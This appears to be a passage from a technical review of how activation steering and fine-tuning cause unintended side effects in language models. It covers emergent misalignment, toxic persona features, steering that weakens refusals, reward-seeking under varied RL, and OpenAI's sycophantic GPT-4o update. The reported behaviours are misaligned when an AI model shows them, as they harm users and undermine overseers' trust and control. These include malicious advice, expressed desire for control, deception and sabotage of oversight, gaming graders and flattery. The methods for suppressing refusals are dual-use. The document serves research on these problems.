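Steering towards thoroughness should increase the disclosure of uncertainty, and steering towards disclosure should reduce thoroughness. Each vector still increases the behaviour it targets, by 0.7 for thoroughness and 1 for disclosure. Without the map, the two forecasts would be $v_T\cdot r_U = 0.6$ and $v_U\cdot r_T = 0.5$, both positive. In this example, the layers in between reverse one of the effects, and comparing the original vectors doesn't reveal this.

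The method can also forecast effects on behaviours that nobody has managed to steer, because a probe only has to detect the behaviour in ordinary text. Cosine similarity requires a working steering direction for both the steered behaviour and the affected one.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Ong and colleagues tested the forecasts by hiding the side-effect measurements for one behaviour at a time, so that either the steered behaviour or the measured one was new to the forecaster. They ranked the side effects from the largest decrease to the largest increase and scored each method by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is perfect and 0 if it is no better than chance. The table gives the range over the three models.

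| Method | What it needs | New steered behaviour | New measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Steering directions | 0.14–0.28 | 0.14–0.23 |
| Probe without the map | Unsteered text | 0.25–0.34 | 0.22–0.29 |
| Probe with the map | Unsteered text | 0.35–0.39 | 0.27–0.37 |
| Copying the most similar behaviour's side effects | Measured matrix | 0.47–0.52 | 0.32–0.52 |
| Highest score that measurement noise allows | Repeated measurement | 0.83–0.91 | 0.79–0.89 |

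The forecast is more accurate than cosine similarity but still far less accurate than the data allow. For any two behaviours, it correctly predicts which will move further upwards 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures exclude behaviours that the probes detect poorly. With all 67 behaviours included, the correlations fall to between 0.16 and 0.30.

The map and probes do better at predicting the direction of the change. Among the 10% of side effects they predicted to be largest, they got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Cosine similarity got 66% to 75% right on its own strongest predictions, and the difference between the two methods is small enough to be chance. The map and probes rank side effects better than cosine similarity and cover more behaviours, but Ong and colleagues haven't shown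 that the method predicts signs better.

Developers probably care most about missing large side effects, and the forecast is weak at catching them. The strongest tenth of its predictions included only about a fifth of the largest tenth of side effects, though it got the sign right for at least 90% of those it caught. To catch about two-thirds of the largest side effects, a developer would have to check half the list.

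The size of a side effect depends mostly on which behaviour is measured, because some behaviours change no matter which behaviour is steered. A list of the behaviours that usually change most identified large side effects better than the forecast did. About two of the list's top five were among the largest effects, compared with one or two of the forecast's top five. Compiling the list requires results from steering other behaviours on the same model, which a company that often steers one model would soon have.

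Most of the error seems to come from the probes. Ong and colleagues also ran the steered model and applied the same probes to the actual change in its activations. The correlations were 0.27 to 0.45, not much better than with the approximate map. When they instead fitted the probes to the effects of other steering vectors, correlations for a new vector rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. A probe that detects empathy in ordinary text apparently relies partly on features that accompany empathy there, and steering can change those features without making the answer more empathetic.

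Forecasting is worthwhile mainly for screening many candidate vectors, because the same unsteered answers can be used for all of them. It needs up to 2,000 of these answers, compared with 128,000 answers to measure the full matrix. A developer with one new vector needs only one row of the matrix, which takes 1,920 answers and gives measured side effects rather than rough forecasts.

### Nine kinds of safety test

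Ong and colleagues measured style, helpfulness and caution, mostly in everyday conversations. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, focus on safety and use established benchmarks. They apply five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Their tests cover nine areas, including social bias, hallucination, reasoning, moral judgment and what they call social behaviours, such as flattering users or trying to keep them talking.

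They steered the models to reduce bias, reduce hallucination, and suppress refusal. Suppressing refusal tests how robust a model's safeguards are. They chose these targets partly because earlier work had attempted them. For example, *Evaluating Feature Steering*, a 2024 case study by Anthropic researchers, tested using a model's internal features to reduce social biases.

If $y$ is a score between 0 and 1 before steering and $y'$ the score afterwards, Siu and colleagues average two quantities over the relevant datasets:

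$$\text{effectiveness} = \text{mean}\left(\frac{y' - y}{1 - y}\right), \qquad \text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\text{mean}\,(y' - y)^2}.$$

Effectiveness measures change on the target, and entanglement measures change on everything else. Raising accuracy on the target from 80% to 90% closes half the remaining gap, so effectiveness is 0.5. If one other score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, entanglement is 0.10, whereas SteerScope's composite would be zero. Entanglement counts both changes as side effects because it squares them, so a developer can't tell from a high entanglement score whether the model got better or worse.

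Social behaviours worsened most, by up to 76% in one case. Reasoning hardly changed, with average entanglement below 2% whatever the target. Developers often test steering for side effects only by checking general ability, and a vector could pass that check while making the model much more prone to flattery.

The side effects also differed between models in ways that would be hard to predict. Steering against hallucination moved one model's political answers 28% to the left and another's 25% to the right. Suppressing refusal made Llama much more likely to agree with toxic statements but barely affected Qwen on the same test. Two methods with the same target could have opposite side effects even on a single model. On Llama, one method for reducing unsupported claims also reduced contradictions of the text the model had been given, while another increased them. The side effects of one model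 or method are therefore a poor guide to those of another, although the methods ranked similarly across three sizes of Qwen.

Siu and colleagues tested two ways to limit side effects. By default, they rejected any steering setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering often had a stronger effect on the target behavior, but entanglement often more than doubled. The second method, *conditional steering*, applies the vector only when a prompt's activations resemble those of prompts it is meant for. For refusal, this was as effective as unfiltered steering, and its side effects were close to those of filtered steering.

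Conditional steering depends on distinguishing relevant prompts from others. Questions that test for bias look much like ordinary instructions, so the method often applied the steering vector when it shouldn't have and worked poorly as a safeguard. It also failed to protect Llama from side effects when steering targeted hallucination. The model became less moral and more biased, and its refusals weakened.

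### Refusal and the cosine check

Weakened refusals are among the most serious side effects of steering. As a quick test for them, developers compute the cosine similarity between a new steering vector and the model's *refusal direction*, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. If the cosine is close to zero, they expect the vector not to affect refusals.

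The evidence on this test conflicts. If it worked, vectors that point more towards refusal would increase refusals more. Ong and colleagues instead found slightly negative correlations between the cosine, which measures this alignment, and the measured effect, from −0.22 to −0.11 on their three models. The negative correlations could be due to chance, but the 95% confidence intervals reached no higher than 0.19, so a useful positive relationship is unlikely.

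Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, which tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They steered traits such as openness and sycophancy, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests under a simple known attack. On all but the smallest model, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation in compliance between vectors. Steering against the refusal direction weakened the safeguards. Steering along it strengthened them, but could also make the model refuse harmless requests.

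Different tests may explain much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues used clearly harmful requests and reported this result for the attack that showed the clearest effect. Ong and colleagues scored how strictly the model handled a mixture of prompts. Most of these gave it no reason to refuse, and none tested its resistance to a determined attack. The cosine may be useful for predicting whether a model will comply when it is already close to doing so, but of little use for predicting how cautious it ordinarily is.

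Even in the setting where the cosine predicted well, reducing it to zero didn't make the vectors safe. When Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, the effect on safety shrank by only about 15% to 25% in the larger models. Overlap with that direction therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions and that later layers can rebuild the removed component.

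Steering vectors made for harmless purposes can also weaken refusals. *Steering Externalities* (2026) describes this effect after steering towards general compliance or towards answers in JSON, a structured data format. A developer working on output format might not think to test refusals.

### Random directions

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, adding even a random direction raised the rate at which models complied with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Sparse autoencoder directions with harmless labels raised it about as much.

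Some random vectors weakened refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the cosine check. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always close to a right angle with any particular direction. With 4,096 dimensions, the typical magnitude of the cosine is about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so a random vector would nearly always pass the check.

As a check on their measurements, Ong and colleagues also steered with random directions at 7.5 times the usual strength. This had almost no effect, changing the judge's scores by about 0.007 points, which seems odd if random directions can weaken safeguards.

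One reason is that the check covered only six entries of the matrix, with one random seed, so it could easily have missed a direction that does damage. Random directions probably vary a lot, so the average of a few is weak evidence about the worst.

The two experiments also measured different things. *The Rogue Scalpel* counts how often a model complies, starting from zero, so a few failures stand out. The matrix averages scores over 96 prompts, only 16 of which are borderline requests. Suppose a model refuses all the borderline requests outright, and a random vector then makes it comply fully with 13% of them, the highest rate in *The Rogue Scalpel*. The refusal score would drop from 4 to 1 on those prompts, lowering the average for borderline requests by 0.39 and the average over all six kinds of conversation by about 0.07. The smallest effect that the matrix can reliably detect is 0.10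 to 0.12, so it could miss this change.

Steering a model in a meaningless direction might make some answers slightly warmer and others slightly colder, so that the changes cancel out and the average stays the same. Changes in how often the model refuses harmful requests can't cancel out this way if it starts by refusing all of them, because the refusal rate can only fall.

Both results can be right. Random directions don't produce the broad, consistent changes in style that meaningful ones do, which supports Ong and colleagues' claim that their matrix records real effects of the vectors. But random directions can still cause rare failures, and a developer would need to test many harmful requests to find them. If the true failure rate is 1%, a test with 100 requests has about a 37% chance of showing no failures.

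### Choosing a less disruptive push

Some side effects may be avoidable without giving up the intended change. Many different activations contain the same amount of a steering direction. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) look for the one that least disturbs everything else.

Let $h$ be the original activation and $d$ the steering direction, both scaled to length 1. The new activation $x$ must also have length 1, and must contain a chosen amount $\alpha$ of the direction. Among all the activations that qualify, their method, COAST, looks for the one that minimises

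$$(x-h)^\top\,\Sigma\,(x-h) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x\rVert = 1,\; d^\top x = \alpha.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ averages $hh^\top$ over activations from ordinary text, much as ROME's matrix $C$ does for keys. It puts a larger penalty on changes along directions that the model uses heavily.

Take an activation $h = (0, 1, 0)$, a steering direction $d = (1, 0, 0)$ and a target of $\alpha = 0.6$. The simplest solution rotates $h$ straight towards $d$ and gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). Now suppose that the first and third numbers usually rise and fall together in ordinary text:

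$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The straight rotation has a side-effect score of 0.40. The best solution, about (0.6, 0.77, −0.23), produces an intended change of the same size with a score of 0.33. Raising the first number also raises every feature that depends on the first and third numbers together, and lowering the third number a little offsets part of that increase.

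Nguyen and colleagues tested the method by steering refusal in four chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and measured side effects as lost accuracy on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. For the same effect on refusal, accuracy was up to 20% higher than with ordinary vector addition.

Most of that gain seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed. The straight rotation also does this and performed almost as well as the full method. Their average accuracy differed by no more than 0.33 percentage points on any of the four models, and each was ahead on two. The full method had a stronger effect on the target in three of the four, by 0.2 to 2.1 points. If features are as unevenly arranged as Nguyen and colleagues argue, accounting for that unevenness should have helped more. Their matrix may be a poor guide to which changes matter, since a direction the model rarely uses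 can still be important when it is used.

Accuracy falls as the calculated disruption rises, with reported correlations stronger than −0.9 on one model. Some of this is expected, because stronger steering increases both the disruption and the loss of accuracy. A harder test would compare vectors of equal strength and check whether those with higher calculated disruption do more harm. The accuracy tests also cover the kind of ability that steering disturbed least in SteeringSafety, so it is still unknown whether less disruptive steering would reduce side effects on flattery or moral judgment.

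## What fine-tuning teaches beyond its training data

Before fine-tuning, a developer can examine only the training examples, not a vector as in steering. Many different rules would fit those examples, so someone could read all of them and still be wrong about what the model will learn. In the best-studied case, the training data was a few thousand pieces of bad code.

### Insecure code

Betley, Tan and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a Python program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers were misaligned, for example by giving malicious advice. This happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a broader set of 48.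 Broad harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on narrow bad data is now known as *emergent misalignment*.

The 6% better indicates how far the behaviour spread, because Betley and colleagues had selected the eight questions. Neither number measures how often an ordinary user would see a malicious answer.

In the control experiment, the assistant's answers again contained insecure code, but the user asked for it and gave a harmless reason, such as a class on computer security. Fine-tuning on these examples produced almost none of the broad misalignment.

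This control is evidence against two simpler explanations for the misalignment. One is that any further training can wear away some of a model's safety training, and the other is that insecure code may resemble text written by malicious people. If either were enough to explain the result, the control model would have become misaligned too, because it also trained on insecure code. The main difference between the datasets was what the code implied about the assistant, which quietly harms the user in one and does what the user asked in the other. The model's behaviour on unrelated questions depended on that difference. A developer who checked only the assistant's answers for security holes couldn't have told the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

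### Bad advice about cars, health and money

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested how widely the effect occurs. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on one kind of answer in one field at a time and tested it on 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

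Models became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of the fields tested, but not after training on correct ones. When asked how to make money quickly, one model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to spot by reading the data.

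Loss of safety training doesn't explain these results well. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests and so had much less safety training to lose. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. They trained o3-mini, an early reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it contains far less information about how a malicious assistant talks than 6,000 written examples do. They infer that the misalignment drew on something already in the model. This time, the version without safety training became much more misaligned than the ordinary one. They suggest that the starting model matters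 more in reinforcement learning because it writes the training text itself.

Fine-tuning that changes fewer weights than full fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues discuss, produced it with a rank-1 LoRA addition to a single weight matrix.

Fine-tuning on good data can also cause some misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained one set of models on the most upvoted chemistry answers from the question-and-answer site StackOverflow and another on the most downvoted. Both sets became broadly misaligned, though the downvoted answers had a larger effect. Wang and colleagues found a milder effect in GPT-4o, which became slightly incoherent and slightly misaligned after 5 to 10 training steps on harmless text written by people. The correct answers in their main experiment came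 from GPT-4o itself, so training on them probably changed the model little. Human answers differ from the model's in many ways besides correctness. Experiments whose only control is training on the model's own correct answers may therefore underestimate the side effects of ordinary fine-tuning.

### A toxic persona

To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues compared its activations before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, trained on some of GPT-4o's original training text, to break the activations at the middle layer into 2.1 million features. For each feature $j$, they calculated how much its average activation $\bar f_j$ on the 44 test questions had risen:

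$$\Delta_j = \bar f_j^{\text{ after}} - \bar f_j^{\text{ before}}.$$

A feature can become more active without contributing to the bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore steered the original GPT-4o along each of 1,000 features with large increases. They adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment.

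The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the *toxic persona* feature, activates most on quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering the original GPT-4o toward it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other features activate on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice. The reasoning models sometimes wrote in their reasoning about playing a "bad boy" or an "edgy persona", which gives some independent support for the persona interpretation.

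Steering along the ten features causes misalignment, which is unsurprising because Wang and colleagues chose them for that effect. The better evidence is that the same features worked across models trained on different data, and that steering against them reduced misalignment. The rise in the toxic persona feature also distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one, but the feature had been selected using largely the same models, so a fair test of it as a detector would need new ones.

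One explanation is that the model learned many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers makes those answers more probable by strengthening a malicious character, which also strengthens that character's other habits.

A toy calculation shows how this could also account for the control experiment. Suppose the model treats the writer of an answer as either a careful assistant, with a weight of 99%, or a villain, with 1%. If the careful assistant supplies insecure code unasked 1% of the time and the villain 90% of the time, then by Bayes' rule a single example raises the villain's weight to

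$$\frac{0.01\times 0.9}{0.01\times 0.9 + 0.99\times 0.01} \approx 48\%.$$

When a user asks for insecure code for a class, the two characters would supply it equally often, so the example leaves the villain's weight at 1%. Fine-tuning doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but it shifts the model in the same direction.

"Persona" is still a loose description, because a developer who knows only that a malicious persona has become stronger can't predict how the model will misbehave. The fine-tuned models misbehaved in different ways. Those trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. None matched the effect of steering along any one feature. Steering GPT-4o along the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but not get more facts wrong, while steering it along one of the sarcasm features did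 cause factual errors.

A follow-up, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), uses a similar comparison to trace misalignment to the training data. It ranks features in a way that cancels out changes due only to the subject of the data, much as the classroom version of the code data controls for the code.

### An early sign, and a quick reversal

Real datasets are rarely all wrong, so Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in datasets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only at 75%. The toxic persona feature was clearly more active at 5% incorrect answers, when the misalignment score was still zero.

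That could give a developer an early warning, though the warning is harder to interpret when a model passes every behavioural test. One result suggests that such a warning can be real. A model trained to cheat on coding tasks scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature had become more active, and it showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on other tests. But the feature was found by searching for a known behaviour. Wang and colleagues repeated the first step of that search using only the training data, without the questions that reveal misalignment, and the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked among the top 100. Someone who didn't know what to look for would have had to interpret the whole list.

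Reversing the misalignment took little training. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 small steps, using about 120 examples, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

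The second round of training didn't fully undo the first, though. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour remained above their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice had mostly stopped behaving maliciously in general, but it was still more likely to write insecure code, the habit the first dataset taught, than the model retrained on secure code.

### Predicting which questions will go wrong

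Reading the training data is an unreliable way to predict what else a model will learn from it. In the most extreme cases, the data contain no visible sign of the trait the model picks up. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) starts with a model trained on text about owls. A second model then trained on lists of numbers, as did its successors, for ten generations in three separate lines. A keyword search found the owl trait in 100 of 180 answers from the first generation trained on numbers and in 38 of 180 from the tenth, compared with none of 300 from the original model.

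Zhang and colleagues looked for a forecast inside the model instead. They used LoRA to fine-tune two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on risky financial advice or insecure code, then had judge models score the answers to hundreds of other questions for harmlessness, from 0 to 100. For each question $i$, they also had the activation $a_i$ that it produced before this fine-tuning. They measured how strongly that activation lay along each of 150 random directions $d_j$,

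$$z_{ij} = (a_i^\top d_j)^2,$$

and fitted a linear formula that turns these 150 numbers into a predicted harmlessness score.

The formula explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in scores on questions that weren't used to fit it. Its typical error was between 16 and 21 points, compared with 24 to 27 for guessing the average for every question. It worked about as well with activations from the pretrained model, before any chat training, as with those from the chat model.

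A developer can use the formula to predict which questions are likely to get the lowest harmlessness scores, but only after fine-tuning the model and scoring its answers to other questions. The formula can't predict before training whether a dataset will make the model misaligned.

Part of the formula's success may also come from differences between the questions. A request for a quick way to make money leaves more room for a harmful answer than a question about dinner guests. In one model trained on insecure code, the harmlessness score fell from almost 100 to 74 on a version of the money question that asked for the answer in a fixed template, but stayed above 99 on the matching question about a dinner party. The formula could do fairly well just by recognising topics that leave more room for harmful answers.

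Comparing these figures with Ong and colleagues' forecasts for steering would be misleading, because the steering forecaster had no results from the vector it was judging, while the fine-tuning forecaster had most of the results from the fine-tuned model. No published test has compared how accurately forecasters predict the effects of a steering vector and a fine-tuning dataset when given the same information about each.

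Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning shifted the activations on test questions in much the same directions as those on the training questions. The shifts were most similar for test questions whose activations had overlapped most with those on the training questions before fine-tuning. At layer 32 of 64, this overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer, it accounted for only 26%. A developer can compute the overlap before any training to get a rough idea of which prompts a dataset will affect. The developer can't tell from the overlap whether the effect will be good or bad, because that depends on the training answers, which the overlap leaves out.

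The amount of misalignment was easier to predict than its content. In most runs, the more closely a model fitted the bad data, the more harmful its other answers became. Zhang and colleagues varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training, hoping to find a schedule that taught the financial advice without the broad misalignment, but none did. In tests with at least 200 questions, no run both fitted the data better than another and scored more than about 4 points higher for harmlessness.

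### Which traits spread during reinforcement learning

Forecasting is even harder in reinforcement learning because the model generates its training data during training, and each update changes what it generates next.

In December 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception and similar risks, and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research proposed a way to study this. Their paper, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a mathematical framework that describes the training pressures making a trait more or less common. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues also tested it on several models and training set-ups. The framework is meant to replace verbal arguments about what training ought to favour with measurable quantities.

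The simplest form of reinforcement learning already shows two such pressures. Suppose a model chooses among a few kinds of answer, where kind $i$ has probability $p_i$ and earns reward $r_i$, and the average reward is $\bar r$. Each kind has an internal score, and a higher score makes it more probable. A training step changes the score in proportion to

$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

The bracketed term means that a trait spreads if answers with it earn more reward than average. The factor $p_i$ also makes common traits change faster than rare ones.

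Suppose a model solves a coding task with cheerful comments 30% of the time, solves it with gloomy comments 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. Both kinds of solution earn a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.4. Each solution beats that average by 0.6, so training raises the score for cheerful solutions by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and the score for gloomy ones by only 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Cheerful solutions become more common relative to gloomy ones, even though both earn the same reward. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes this rich-get-richer effect, in which training can exaggerate a model's initial tendencies in aspects of behaviour that the reward ignores.

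*Physics of RL*, which uses a separate toy model, hypothesises that more varied training tasks also make *reward-seeking* more likely, which means working out what the grader wants and supplying it. This might happen because variety gives each specialised trick fewer chances to earn reward. If 1,000 training steps all use one kind of task, a trick that suits that task can earn reward in all of them. If the steps cover 100 kinds of task, each specialised trick gets about 10 steps, while working out what the grader wants can still earn reward in all 1,000. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start very rare and still become dominant if the training is varied enough.

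Developers usually add variety to stop a model from learning narrow tricks, so this would be a side effect of a sensible precaution. The hypothesis describes a tendency, however. To make a forecast for a particular model using the simple formula, a developer would need to know how often a trait occurs and how much extra reward it brings. The developer can estimate both by sampling answers, but only for traits that somebody has thought to measure.

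Knowing the starting model and the prompts isn't always enough to predict the result of fine-tuning, because chance also plays a part. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) ran reinforcement learning 60 times on the same 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, with the prompts in the same order each time. The model chose its own rewards, from 0 to 9. All 60 runs ended up somewhat different. Some models claimed to have feelings, one became a party loyalist, and another wrote strings of hyphenated words. Zhong calls the work a toy project, and letting a model reward itself probably amplifies small random differences far more than a fixed grader would.

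More regular patterns can emerge across many runs. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how agents trained on more than 100 sequences of tasks behaved in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that the environments' most salient features drove how the agents' behaviour generalised.

### An accident in production

Companies occasionally report such side effects in their own training. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked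 beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway, added instructions to the system prompt three days later to reduce the damage, and then took about a day to return to the previous version. Restoring the old weights reversed every change in the update, so the rollback can't show which one caused the sycophancy.

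The OpenAI case shows that unintended learning occurs in commercial training as well as in experiments with deliberately bad data, and that a side effect can pass a company's usual tests. It doesn't show how often that happens, because companies choose which failures to publish and may never notice others. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and didn't report repeating the training run with only the suspected cause removed. Betley and colleagues did run that kind of test, changing the user's request while keeping the insecure code. The case also doesn't show that steering would have been safer, because OpenAI reported no attempt to produce the same improvements with a steering vector. Siu and colleagues found that steering can also make models more prone to flattery while hardly affecting their reasoning scores.

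## Whether avoiding or constraining training prevents unintended learning

Fine-tuning can teach a model things that nobody meant to teach it. Steering the model instead can't create new circuits, but it can activate existing ones that are normally inactive. If this leads the model to give dishonest advice, the user is harmed as much as if the advice came from a new circuit.

If the side effects of fine-tuning come mostly from circuits the model already had, steering could produce many of them too. Avoiding training would then reduce the developer's risk less than it seems to.

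### New circuits and old ones

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies a simple form of sycophancy, in which a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly but switches to a wrong option when the user adds a hint such as "I think the answer is B". A common explanation is that models learn this behavior when developers train them to be assistants.

To find which attention heads make a model switch from a correct answer to a wrong one when given a hint, the researchers ran each question with and without the hint. They then replaced a head's output on the hinted version with its output on the unhinted version. If this restored the correct answer, the head had helped cause the switch. In three of five models, replacing eight of these heads together reversed 69–92% of the switches across four kinds of hint, while replacing eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

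Assistant training doesn't seem to have created these heads. When Gupta, Zhang and Jin copied the heads' query and output weights from the pretrained model into the finished assistant, the assistant followed hints about as often as before. Most pretrained models already followed hints when given the questions as plain text. In chat format, they rarely answered correctly in the first place, which made it hard to see that they followed hints.

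In chat format, a pretrained Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters needed very little training to start following hints. After LoRA fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained hints, it followed them at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Steering had the same effect without training the steered model. Gupta, Zhang and Jin took the average difference between the two models' activations at one layer and added it to the pretrained model. The steered model chose the hinted wrong answer on 87% of test questions, compared with 78% for the version trained on 939,000 examples. Adding a random direction had no such effect. The steered model was also worse at the questions without hints, with 40% correct against 79%, so it may have followed some hints because it was less able to answer the questions without them.

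Sometimes training does seem to build something new. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on code with hidden security holes. With full fine-tuning, its rate of insecure code rose from 3% early in training to about 11%, but no more than 0.75% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned at any checkpoint. In matching runs on the same data, 3.4% of answers were misaligned with LoRA, compared with 0.3% with full fine-tuning. Unlike full fine-tuning, LoRA also moved the model's activations towards a direction associated with a malicious persona.

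The proposed explanation is that full fine-tuning had enough capacity to build a circuit just for insecure code, while LoRA had to rely on a persona already in the model. If so, the new circuit was the safer outcome, and training fewer parameters made the side effects worse. Full fine-tuning can still cause broad misalignment. After training on openly harmful medical advice, about 22% of answers were misaligned with full fine-tuning and 25–28% with LoRA. The two methods also used different learning rates, and the contrast may not hold outside the Qwen2.5 family.

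### Finding a persona before the bad training

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to trace emergent misalignment to something the model already contained. The experiments used one chat model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. The "untouched" version had already been through ordinary assistant training but had not yet been fine-tuned on bad data.

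Nadaf had the model generate an answer under a neutral prompt, then ran the model on that answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as cautious. The answer was identical both times, so any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the writer.

Twelve such pairs in each of four fields (medicine, finance, sport and code) gave a set of differences for each field. Nadaf summarised each set by its four main directions, which together span a *subspace*. If the columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ hold the $k$ directions for two fields, scaled to length 1 and at right angles to each other, the overlap between the subspaces is

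$$\frac{1}{k}\,\lVert U_a^\top U_b\rVert^2,$$

which is 1 if the subspaces are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Two planes that share a line and are otherwise at right angles have an overlap of 0.5. The four fields had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces, so the model represents a reckless doctor and a reckless programmer in partly the same way. Most of what they share isn't writing style. A subspace built in the same way from contrasts such as formal and casual overlapped with the shared persona subspace by only 0.18.

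### Adding the persona without training

To test whether the persona is enough to cause misalignment, Nadaf steered the untouched model along the leading persona direction $u$ at three middle layers:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,s\,u.$$

Here $s$ is the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, so $\alpha = 0.3$ means the added vector is 30% as long as a typical activation. The share of misaligned answers was 0.0% at $\alpha = 0.10$, 0.3% at 0.15, 5.6% at 0.20, 19.8% at 0.25 and 45.4% at 0.30. A random vector of the same length caused no misalignment at any of these strengths. Fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice made 27.7% of its answers misaligned.

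The model could already behave this badly, and the vector made it do so. Nadaf built the direction from descriptions of a dangerously reckless writer, so the 45.4% isn't an estimate of how often steering goes wrong by accident. A vector meant to make answers brief might never produce a rate close to that.

The effect also occurs in other models and with directions that were not made from prompts. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that directions taken from narrowly fine-tuned models cause broad misalignment in models without that fine-tuning, across several model families.

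At $\alpha = 0.5$ in Nadaf's experiment, only 4.7% of the answers were still coherent, and 87% of those were misaligned. The measured misalignment rate nevertheless dropped to 5.4%, because the test counts incoherent answers as not misaligned. A developer who looked only at this rate could mistake a broken model for a safe one.

### Taking the persona away during training

Nadaf then ran the opposite test, to find out whether misalignment can form without the persona. During fine-tuning on the financial advice, Nadaf removed the persona subspace from every activation $h$ at the same three layers:

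$$h' = h - QQ^\top h,$$

where the columns of $Q$ are the persona directions for that layer. Nadaf switched the removal off before testing, so the test shows what the weights had learned rather than what the removal was hiding.

When Nadaf removed the persona subspace, none of the 2,100 test answers were misaligned, down from 27.7%. Removing a random subspace of the same rank instead gave a rate of 27.5%. The result held after a second pass through the training data (0.02%, against 25.3% with no removal) and after a switch to dangerous advice about extreme sports. The persona subspace overlaps with the direction that represents the model's usual assistant character, so removing it might have worked by damaging that character. But removing only the part at right angles to the assistant direction still gave 0.0%.

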